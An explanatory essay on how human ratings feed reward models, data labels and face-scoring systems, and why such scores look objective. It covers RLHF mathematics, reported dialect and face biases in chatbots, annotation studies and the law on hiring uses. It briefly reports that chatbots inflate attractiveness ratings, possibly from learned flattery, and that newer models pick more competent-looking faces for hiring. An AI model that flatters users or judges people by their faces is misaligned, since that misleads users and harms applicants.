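Chatbot developers use ratings more directly. A language model first learns to continue text from the web, which doesn't make it helpful or polite. Many developers then train it on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
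3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It reads a question and an answer and puts out a score.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer. Training reduces the following quantity, averaged over all the choices:

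loss = −log (1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the rater chose and r₂ the score of the other. If the model gives them 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.37. If it swaps those scores, the loss is 1.17, so training pushes the scores towards the rater's order.

Step 4 can turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. To stop the chatbot from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, multiplied by a number β. If training finds the best possible balance, the chatbot's new behaviour is:

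new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original chatbot writes half of its answers in a formal style and half in a casual one, and raters choose the formal answer 60 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score formal answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

| β | Formal answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
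| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the style that 40 percent of raters preferred almost disappears, even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

### When raters differ for hidden reasons

Raters may disagree because of something the developer did not record, such as their income, their politics or what they wanted from the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context and gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If most of the raters are well off, they will tend to prefer answers that leave out grants for low-income students, and the chatbot will learn to mention these grants less.

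A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the rater. Suppose 80 percent of students value an answer without grant information at 5 and an answer with it at 4, while the other 20 percent value them at 0 and 10. The answer with the information has a higher average value (5.2 against 4.0), but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons and gets the lower reward.

With more than two possible answers, the top-ranked answer need not be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. For example, if 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, and the other 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A, then B ranks first because it wins 70 percent of its comparisons and A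 wins only 60 percent.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had not shown raters answer C, A would have scored highest. The alternatives that the developer happened to include can therefore affect which group of raters the model favours.

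B may be a reasonable compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But the developer did not choose it deliberately and cannot tell from the scores that raters disagreed.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models also treat dialects differently. It compared texts in African American English with matching texts in white mainstream English, the English typical of white Americans. Reward models predicted people's preferences about 4 percent less accurately on average for the African American English texts, and often gave them lower scores. When questions were in African American English, the models still favoured replies in white mainstream English.

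The raters may not have caused this pattern. A reward model is usually a language model with further training, so it may have learned the pattern from web text before it was trained on any ratings. Some people who write in African American English may also prefer a chatbot that doesn't imitate them. The lower accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the reward model is worse at predicting what people want when they write in this dialect.

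### Chatbots as judges of faces

Many chatbots now accept photographs, and some users ask how attractive they look. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared four chatbots' ratings of 102 faces with ratings of the same faces by 2,513 people. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). The average rating was 3.02 from people, 4.41 from GPT-5.3, 4.53 from Claude Sonnet 4, 4.69 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.21 from Grok 4.20.

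The chatbots ranked the faces much as people did. The rank correlation with the average human rating was about 0.75 for three chatbots and 0.58 for Grok, compared with 0.59 for a typical human rater. This comparison favours the chatbots, because the researchers averaged between 6 and 41 runs of each one, while each person rated a face once. Judging by the variation between runs, a single answer from Grok would correlate with the human average at only about 0.34, and one from GPT-5.3 at about 0.68.

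The chatbots also scored groups differently from the human raters. People scored men 0.65 points lower than women, while the chatbots' gap was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Relative to White faces, all four chatbots scored Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points higher than people did, although the set contained only about 13 Black faces. The chatbots used a narrower range of scores, which shrinks every gap, but that can't fully explain the differences, because three of the chatbots' scores fell with age about as steeply as people's did.

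Grandas and colleagues offer several explanations for the high scores. Training on human feedback may have taught the chatbots to flatter, safety measures may discourage low scores, or the well-lit studio portraits may look better than the pictures the chatbots learned from. The researchers call these explanations speculative and did not test them. They all work for or with Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice and so competes with free chatbots.

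In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed chatbots pairs of computer-generated faces that psychologists had altered to look more or less competent or trustworthy. The faces in each pair differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations on the trait. GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face 87.8 percent of the time and the more trustworthy-looking one 72.7 percent of the time.

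It also answered questions that a photograph cannot answer. When asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, it chose the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7 percent of the time. The researchers then asked four models whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often each model chose the more competent-looking face.

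| Model | Who is more competent? | Hiring and investment | Hiring and investment, closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to real applicants. If the trait follows a bell curve, two random people differ by 2 standard deviations or more about 16 percent of the time, and by 6 or more in only about one in 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o showed no bias on the closest pairs, but the three newer models did. The models were given only faces and had to choose one, so the experiment doesn't show how much a face would matter alongside a CV.

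Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face only 62.7 percent of the time, and so suggest that the models amplify human bias. But that figure partly reflects disagreement between people. A model that has learned the most common opinion can, like a majority vote, look far more biased than a typical person without having a stronger prejudice.

Neither study shows that rater labels caused the results. Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned the bias from written descriptions of people, though they can't rule out that the training data included labelled faces. In 66 percent of trials, GPT-4o also chose the macaque that people considered nicer as the more trustworthy, which suggests a general association rather than memorised ratings. Research on CLIP also shows that ratings are not necessary for a model to develop this kind of bias. *Social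 perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) found that CLIP makes social judgements about faces, and *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency* found that impressions of trustworthiness appeared only in the CLIP models with the most training data. It also found that the models reflected a bias more strongly when it was more widely shared in a society.

### Models that label in place of people

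Developers and researchers increasingly use language models instead of paid raters to label text. The labels reflect the mix of web text and human feedback that shaped the model, so it is harder to tell whose views they represent.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual raters. The tasks were to judge toxicity (in two datasets), offensiveness and politeness. The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. They agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters about toxicity in the one toxicity dataset that recorded race. The estimated probability of agreement was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group.

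Disagreement among the raters mattered much more, partly because no single label can match all the raters when they disagree. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt also mattered, but less consistently.

Brown and colleagues go too far in concluding that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. They compared broad categories, such as white and non-white, and averaged over whole collections, which can hide large differences on a few comments, as with the Wikipedia comments discussed earlier. Within each dataset, the three models' labels also tended to agree with those of the same groups, so using several models instead of one may not add much variety.

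A common compromise is to have a model draft the labels and ask people to confirm or correct them. The corrections are then no longer independent of the model. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, participants changed their answer in about a third of the cases when the network disagreed with them. If raters did the same, and they would label 40 percent of a group's comments toxic on their own but the model labelled 60 percent toxic, about 47 percent would end up labelled toxic.

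In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of showing raters a model's suggestions on subjective tasks. Raters who saw the suggestions were no faster than those who worked alone, but they felt more confident. They often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models also appeared more accurate when tested against these labels, because the raters had moved their answers towards a model's.

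## Why the resulting scores look objective

Many people would call a beauty model's score objective because the model returns it within seconds, to one decimal place, and applies the same formula to everyone. But a score built on opinions is objective in only some senses of the word.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People call a number objective because it is repeatable, meaning the same input always produces it; because it is impersonal, meaning no single person's whim decides it; or because it is factual, meaning there is something other than opinion for it to match. A number can have one of these properties without the others.

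| Number | Repeatable | Impersonal | A fact to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a bathroom scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age estimated by a model trained on dates of birth | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may be wrong |
| One judge's score in a beauty contest | No | No | No |
| Beauty score from a model trained on 60 people's average ratings | Yes | Yes | No |

The beauty model gives the same image file the same score every time because the numbers adjusted during training stay fixed afterwards. But the same person can get different scores from different images. The reporter who tried How Normal Am I? raised his score considerably by moving closer to the camera. Chatbots that rate photographs often give different answers from one run to the next, even for the same file.

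With 60 raters, the score is also impersonal. A rater who changes a score from 1 to 5 moves the average by 4/60, or less than 0.07 points. Each rater has more influence in a smaller pool. Most of the generated pictures behind LAION's aesthetic filter had a single rating, so one person decided the label. An impersonal score can still be biased. If all 60 raters mark a group down by 0.4 points, the group's average falls by that amount, even though no individual's whim produced the result.

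The score can be right or wrong about what those 60 people would have said, which makes it similar to an opinion poll. A poll finding that 60 percent of voters think a candidate is honest can be a careful, objective record of what voters think, but it does not measure the candidate's honesty. Wouters made the same distinction in the University of Melbourne's announcement of Biometric Mirror, calling it "inappropriate to draw meaningful conclusions about psychological states" from the system.

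### How the opinion drops out of sight

Most people who see a score have no reason to connect it with a poll, because developers rename the raters' opinions several times before displaying the score. The table traces these name changes from the five raters' scores for the invented face in the first section to the 3.6 that a visitor later received.

| Step | Usual name | Full description |
|---|---|---|
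| Five people score a photograph 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Annotations | Five strangers' opinions |
| The developer stores 3.2 | Ground truth | The average of those opinions |
| A test compares predictions with held-back labels | Accuracy | Agreement with the same raters' average opinions of other faces |
| The screen shows 3.6 | Your attractiveness | An estimate of the average score those raters would have given you |

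Each name is a convenient abbreviation, and nobody has to deceive anyone for the opinion to disappear.

Some disagreement disappears before the ratings are averaged. Munir and colleagues report that projects commonly choose raters by their past accuracy, their speed and how rarely they disagree with others. A rater who often dissents may therefore get less work, and the remaining raters will seem more unanimous than the public is. Developers also have good privacy reasons not to name raters, but if a dataset leaves out their ages and backgrounds too, its users cannot tell whose opinions the labels reflect.

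The average looks more exact than it is. The scores 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 average 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.3 and a standard error of 0.58. Five other people from the same population could easily have produced a 2.6 or a 3.8, but the stored 3.2 doesn't show this. Munir and colleagues describe ground truth as something people manufacture through a series of choices, many of them invisible, rather than something they discover.

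The decimal on the screen also makes the score look more precise. Suppose a model has a typical error of 0.33 points, like the best one that Liang and colleagues tested, and gives one visitor a 3.6 and another a 3.4. If its errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that the raters would have ranked the two visitors in the opposite order.

Biometric Mirror displayed a second number beside each trait, the model's confidence in its answer. This was confidence about which of three levels the crowd would have chosen, but a visitor could easily mistake it for certainty about their character. Wouters and colleagues gave the results a plain three-column layout, like the output of an old mainframe computer, partly to show that no further interpretation had taken place in the background. The scores still depended on interpretations made years earlier, when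 people looked at photographs of strangers and judged how weird they seemed.

### Mechanical objectivity and trust in numbers

The idea that a procedure is trustworthy because it keeps human judgement out dates to the nineteenth century, according to *Objectivity* (2007) by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. They call it mechanical objectivity. Earlier makers of scientific atlases saw it as their job to draw a typical or perfect specimen, which took judgement. Their successors came to distrust that judgement and tried to record specimens with instruments such as cameras.

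Daston and Galison's *Objectivity* opens with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who studied splashes. For years he drew what he glimpsed by the light of a spark, and his drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed splashes in the 1890s, they were irregular. He had seen irregular ones before but had treated them as defects.

Galton's composite portraits date from the same period and have a similar appeal, since Galton blended the faces by timing the exposures and no artist touched the result. But he still chose which men to photograph. A beauty model is even further removed from Worthington's camera, because its averaging and fitting, though mechanical, are applied to the kind of judgement that mechanical objectivity was meant to exclude.

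In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that numerical rules appeal most to officials whose judgement outsiders do not trust. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis largely to defend its dams and other water projects against political opponents and rival agencies. The calculations let the engineers present contested decisions as something other than their own preference.

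An employer who rejects an applicant because of a score can present the decision as the result of a rule rather than a personal judgement. A fixed rule also stops an official from favouring friends, but it prevents favouritism only in how it is applied. If the people who supplied its inputs shared a preference, the rule will apply that preference to everyone.

### What visitors made of Biometric Mirror

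Wouters and colleagues interviewed 40 visitors to Biometric Mirror for about six minutes each. Most did not believe its psychological analysis, usually because it didn't match how they saw themselves. One man given a low score for responsibility objected that he had cared for his disabled brother. Visitors, journalists and social media users compared the system to horoscopes and phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

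A few people believed the system's result. One visitor reasoned that it had to be right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". Another, whom the system had apparently called introverted, first partly agreed, then denied it, and finally said it depended. The researchers conclude that people misunderstand how objective such algorithms are, since the algorithms rely on a crowd's subjective ratings.

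Visitors most often lost faith in the system when it clearly got their race wrong, since race was one of the few traits they could check. That error gave them a reason to doubt the weirdness score too. Visitors whose race and age came out right might have trusted the other results more than was warranted, because accuracy about age is not evidence of accuracy about character.

These were short interviews with people who had chosen to play with a screen on a university campus, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also saw a lot of laughter, and visitors photographed their results to compare them with friends'. A bad score had no consequences there, and some visitors would probably have taken the numbers more seriously in a job interview.

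Three recruitment firms and a supplier of face recognition technology took the predictions seriously enough to contact Wouters and colleagues about working together. One of the recruiters wanted to build the analysis into its hiring process. The researchers, who considered most of the predictions close to random, declined. They suggest that differences in press coverage contributed to the confusion, since some foreign reports mentioned only an algorithm that could read personality from a single photograph and left out the work's ethical purpose.

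### When people follow an algorithm

Experiments can separate the effect of a number from the effect of its supposed source. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, the average of earlier participants' answers, but some were told that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. The researchers then calculated:

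weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The result is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Cohen's d, in the last column, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The figure for songs is calculated from the test statistic that Logg and colleagues report.

| Task | People | Weight if "algorithm" | Weight if "people" | d |
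|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The attraction task closely resembles a pooled beauty score. Participants read about a man called Mike or a woman called Julia, saw a photograph of a possible partner, and predicted from 1 to 100 how attractive and how funny Mike or Julia would find that person and how much they would enjoy a dinner date. They then received the average of 48 people's answers as advice. For the attractiveness of Mike's possible partner, that average was 64. A participant whose first guess was 40 would typically have moved to about 49 if told the 64 came from "an algorithm" and to about 46 if told it came from 48 people.

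The descriptions of Mike and Julia differed only in their pronouns, so the two people were evidently invented, and no answer could have been correct. Participants could not have learned from experience that algorithms do better at this task.

Telling people where the numbers came from might not remove the effect. In the weight-guessing task, participants in the algorithm group were told that the algorithm had calculated its advice from earlier participants' estimates, and they still relied on the advice more than the other group did. They may have assumed that the calculations corrected people's mistakes. The extra trust helped in that task because the advice was only one pound off.

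Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice. They probably expected this partly because *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) had reported that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted the percentile at which real business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

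In this task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for people's. But participants who had watched the model make forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for those who had not (d of about 0.7). Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. In the four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen both the model and a person make forecasts were less likely to bet on the model, although most of them had seen it do better. The test statistics correspond to correlations of between 0.12 and 0.38.

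The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it err, while Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no errors. A conference abstract in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) offers an explanation for the loss of trust. People expected AI to perform more consistently than humans, so they revised their opinion of it more after the same change in performance, whether for better or worse. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants the same information about how much the AI and the humans varied. People thus seem to treat a machine's mistake as evidence that it is broken.

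People most reliably come to doubt an algorithm when they see it make a mistake, but a beauty score is largely protected from this. Dietvorst and colleagues could show participants the students' true percentiles, but no one can show a user their true attractiveness. A user may dislike the score or find it implausible, but never learns that it was off by 0.7. The lack of a true value is the best reason to doubt the score, yet it also prevents users from seeing the score proved wrong.

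More recently, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants and found a slight aversion to AI, with an average d of −0.21. This does not support a general claim that people trust machines more than people. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person's response to AI would be less favourable than another's response to a human about 56 percent of the time. Responses varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues describe the resistance as rapidly changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

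According to MIT Sloan's summary, a second review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and proposes that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. People could prefer either AI or a human to judge a face. Someone who wants to know how strangers will see a profile picture may expect a computer to do better than a polite friend, while someone whose job application depends on the judgement may want a person who will consider their circumstances.

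People can also follow a system they would not say they prefer. In *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), 528 people screened résumés with AI recommendations, and biased recommendations changed their decisions.

### Whose judgement people imagine

Users who are not told who the raters were may make their own assumptions about them. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz investigated whether people associate AI with a race even when it has no face, voice or name in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Dolan describes the work on the psychology news site PsyPost in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (2026).

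In one study, 459 American adults, divided equally among White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino participants, chose which racial group they associated with AI, a chatbot, a computer and three other technologies. They chose White for 72 percent of the technologies on average. A list of races pushes people to pick one, so in another study 465 adults could write whatever they liked. They named a race for 75 percent of the technologies, and 71 percent of those answers, or about 53 percent of all answers, were White. Participants' own race made no difference to the pattern.

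According to Dolan, this association was correlated with greater trust in AI recommendations, but that does not establish that the association causes the trust. The comparison of training data is more informative. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on Black and Latino adults' data than to identical systems described as trained on White adults' data or on data from an unspecified source.

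Participants thus treated a system with no stated source much like one trained on White people's data. That would be a nearly correct guess for Peterson and colleagues' face ratings, since most of the raters were White. But the result also complicates the case for openness. If a company named its raters, users would understand the score better, but some would discount it out of prejudice against the raters rather than doubts about the method.

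Other research has produced less uniform results. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), people played a cooperation game with AI agents presented as having different racial identities, and the players' own demographic group significantly affected how they played. Scientific American reports that studies of robots, which unlike chatbots have a visible body, often reach different conclusions about whether people see them as having a race.

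Information about labelling can also reassure people. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, gave 430 people a prototype classification system and varied how well its training data seemed to have been labelled. Good labelling made the data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system, but not if its performance showed racial bias. Users of a beauty-scoring system would rarely see such bias, because each user normally gets only their own score and a gap between groups shows up only across many faces. A notice that 60 trained volunteers had rated every photograph might therefore increase trust without showing whether the volunteers shared a prejudice.

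When people learn of discrimination, they tend to be less angry if an algorithm was responsible. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) found this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. Participants were less angry mainly because they did not think an algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible.

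An algorithm has no motive, but if it learned from people's ratings, the raters may have had one, or whoever decided to score applicants' faces may have. Examining only the model would not reveal either motive.

### Whether a model is easier to correct than a person

The strongest defence of such models is that a biased model is easier to examine and repair than a biased person. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided that companies have to keep the necessary records. A manager may not know why she rejected an applicant, or may not say, whereas investigators can run any number of test cases through a model, and its outputs do not change because it is being tested.

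Repeatability is what makes this work. Suppose an auditor edits 100 photographs so that only skin colour changes, and compares the model's scores for the two versions of each face. If the differences vary from face to face with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the auditor learns the average difference with a standard error of 0.03. Now suppose a human judge is equally biased, but that each of the judge's scores also varies at random by about a point. The auditor would need roughly 2,300 pairs for the same precision:

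(0.3² + 1² + 1²) / 0.03² ≈ 2,300

A human judge would get tired and start to recognise the faces. Once an auditor has found a bias in the model, the developer can change the formula and so change every later score, but no employer can adjust a thousand interviewers that way.

An auditor can check an age model's estimates against dates of birth, but scores built on opinions have no such record to check against. In a beauty model, an auditor can establish that darker skin lowers the score by 0.2 points, but not what the difference ought to be. Nor can the audit determine whether to remove the difference, because that depends on what the score is used for.

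The auditor also needs access to the model. Each visitor to Biometric Mirror saw one set of results, which is enough to reveal only an obvious mistake. Someone who can run a model thousands of times can measure its bias, but usually needs individual raters' scores to find out whether the bias came from the raters. A developer who kept only the averages cannot supply those scores.

Developers also have a reason not to correct for prejudice in the training labels, because a corrected model looks less accurate on test labels that contain the same prejudice. A company that advertises its model's accuracy would have to publish a lower figure and explain why the corrected model is better.

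Putting a person in charge of the final decision is not a substitute for correcting the model. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants were supposed to make the decisions themselves, yet the AI's bias affected them.

Correcting for bias cannot make an invalid score valid. A developer could adjust a trustworthiness model until every ethnic group had the same average score and editing the skin colour in a photo did not change the result. That would be an improvement, but the model would still give higher scores to people whose mouths turn up slightly at rest, and its scores would not help a lender predict who repays their debts.

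## Where scores of people are used, and the law on them

Companies openly sell scores that rate people's faces, mostly to the people being rated. There is less evidence that employers, dating services or social platforms act on such scores. Hamel and Busch, for example, mention talent screening and the selection of profile pictures only as potential uses of beauty models.

### Apps that score a user's face

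The website FaceAnalysis scores photographs from 1 to 10. According to its *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score*, its model learned from thousands of photographs rated by 60 people. Those numbers are consistent with Liang and colleagues' dataset, which has 5,500 faces and 60 volunteer raters, but they could also fit another dataset.

The company recommends uploading three to five photographs of the same person for "a more objective score". Averaging several photographs evens out differences in lighting and expression, but it cannot remove a prejudice that the 60 raters shared. The company also sensibly advises users not to compare people across demographic groups.

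An app developer can score faces for beauty without training a model or knowing who the raters were. Tencent Cloud's documentation describes a face-analysis service that returns a "Beauty" score along with age, gender and smile.

Many newer apps serve "looksmaxxing", the effort to become as attractive as possible, which is popular with teenage boys. In *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, an opinion piece for MedPage Today, Austria (2026) describes trying LooksMax AI, Umax and PSL. All three showed examples of success with symmetrical faces, light eyes, fair skin and prominent bones. Austria did not pay for a subscription and never received a score, so the piece shows which looks the apps promote but not how they score people with dark skin. *Face Rating*, the App Store listing for a similar app, includes skin tone among the traits that the app's "proprietary" engine evaluates.

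The name PSL comes from three internet forums whose members rated faces on a scale from 1 to 8. People still rate faces this way by hand. The magazine Dazed quotes an organiser who tests would-be raters on several faces before verifying them. If passing means matching the group's existing taste, the verified raters will agree closely with each other but represent very few people.

The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes sites that compare two users' scores live and declare a winner while viewers mock the loser in a chat. Evaristo's *Site que transforma aparência em uma competição online gera polêmica* (2026) reports on one such site that uses terms from the "manosphere", a group of online communities centred on men's grievances. Public ridicule can hurt users whether or not the scores accurately predict people's opinions.

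### Damage to self-image

Researchers have not yet shown directly that these scores harm people's self-image. The Korea Times article reports that Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, thinks people who are already anxious about their looks could take a low score as an objective verdict and respond by eating too little or exercising too much. The article adds that no direct research shows that the ratings cause such behaviour. Branley-Bell also warns that an abusive partner could use a low score to humiliate someone, but there is no direct evidence of this yet either.

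Clinicians' observations are the main evidence so far. Austria cites the psychiatrist Gene Beresin, who reports a sharp rise in the number of adolescent boys whose preoccupation with their looks has led to eating disorders and body dysmorphia (a distressing fixation on supposed flaws). In the Australian Psychological Society's *APS in the Sunday Telegraph*, the psychologist Kelly Gough worries that users whose ratings do not improve will move from skincare to injections and surgery. A clinician interviewed for CU Anschutz's *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* says female patients describe influencers who promote peptides and other supplements.

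These accounts are a good reason to study the apps, but they cannot show how much harm the scores do. Clinicians mostly see people who are already in difficulty, and boys who dislike their faces may be more likely to download a rating app. Influencers, forums and ordinary bullying could produce the same symptoms. The Conversation's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives* reports that selfie-editing tools significantly affect young people's body image, but editing a picture is different from receiving a score.

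To separate the effect of the score from these other influences, researchers could randomly assign adult volunteers to receive a score, written comments or no feedback, and measure their satisfaction with their looks before and several weeks afterwards. Giving low scores to teenagers, the group that worries clinicians most, would be harder to justify. Teenagers can already get them, though, since none of the three apps Austria tried meaningfully checked the user's age.

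### Job interviews

In hiring, the main harm is a lost opportunity. An applicant screened out because of a score may never learn that the score existed, while someone who pays for a face rating at least sees the result.

The best-documented case is HireVue, an American company whose software records applicants answering standard questions and helps employers sort them. EPIC (2021), a privacy organisation, reports that the company claimed to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, that these tools were unproven, opaque and prone to bias. HireVue denied doing anything illegal, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

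According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. It said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". This is evidence that facial analysis contributed little to the predictions, but not that it had treated any group unfairly. EPIC's complaint is not evidence of unfair treatment either, because it contains allegations rather than findings. To measure lost opportunities, an investigator would need to know how each group scored, whom employers invited, and ideally how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

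Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue still assessed applicants automatically, using their intonation and behaviour. Excluding facial data prevents a model from responding directly to skin colour, but speech can also reveal a person's background. If the labels come from interviewers who mark down unfamiliar accents or dialects, a speech model can learn that prejudice, as the offensive-language classifiers did.

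### Dating services

Tinder acknowledged in 2016 that it gave users an internal desirability score, and said in 2019 that it no longer relied on it. The score aggregated other users' judgements of a person, taken from their swipes, and did not require a model to rate photographs. A shared preference among users could still lower a group's scores and reduce how often its members were shown to others.

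The Next Web reports a stronger claim by Tijmen Schep, the artist behind How Normal Am I?, that dating apps such as Tinder use algorithms like his to match people whom the software rates as equally attractive. The article cites no document or test to support this, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If a service did rank people this way, it would harm users whom it rarely showed to potential partners, and they could easily mistake being shown rarely for being rejected.

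### Who appears in video feeds

There is documentary evidence that TikTok limited people's reach because of their looks, but through written rules for human moderators rather than a learned score. In *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* (2020), The Intercept published an internal document with instructions for moderators to keep certain videos out of the "For You" feed, where most videos find a large audience. The grounds included "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles", dwarfism and an "abnormal body shape". The stated reason was that unattractive videos could drive away new users.

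A TikTok spokesperson said that the rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use when The Intercept obtained them. The document did not mention bullying, and The Intercept's sources said that moderators had followed the rules until at least late 2019. The people affected lost viewers, and perhaps income, without being told why. The documents do not show how many people this happened to.

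The moderation document gives instructions to human moderators, which are not evidence that TikTok's software has learned to rank faces. Many people believe that the software does rate faces. Plastic Surgery Practice's *Changing Your Face for Your Following* cites the document and calls it "likely" that TikTok gives every face a numerical ranking and promotes attractive people.

West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, tested TikTok's app by displaying tens of thousands of FairFace photographs on a screen in front of a phone and recording what the software inferred from the camera picture. The app counted faces and estimated each person's age and sex, even when the user had not chosen a filter. It did poorly with children, giving those aged two or younger a median age of 13, and its estimates of sex were least certain for Black people. West and colleagues traced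 the results to an encrypted file on the phone. They did not report an attractiveness score or show that the estimates affected the feed.

In November 2026 the software engineer Ayo Omolewa said he had found such a score. According to 24 Horas' *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (2026), he extracted models from the TikTok app and put them on a website where people can try them. He reported that the attractiveness model was biased against darker skin and older faces. TikTok had not publicly confirmed that the models existed or how they worked.

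Omolewa's account is more specific than the earlier rumours. He says the models ran on ByteNN, and West and colleagues had also found TikTok's age and sex model in a software library with that name. But even if the app contains an attractiveness model, it might use the score to adjust a beauty filter rather than to decide who sees a video. Establishing suppression would require internal ranking data or an experiment that posted otherwise identical videos with different faces. Nothing public shows whose ratings trained the model.

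### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by use. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as facial images, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission states in its guidelines that this includes recruitment. The ban would therefore cover software that inferred from a video interview how nervous an applicant felt, but not software that rated how attractive they looked, because attractiveness is not an emotion.

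The ban applies less clearly to scores for "emotional intelligence", because someone can assess how well an applicant understands other people's feelings without inferring what the applicant feels. HireVue told The Next Web in 2020 that it did not analyse candidates' emotional states, although it had advertised a measure of emotional intelligence. Whether the ban applied to such a product would depend on what the product inferred, and from what data.

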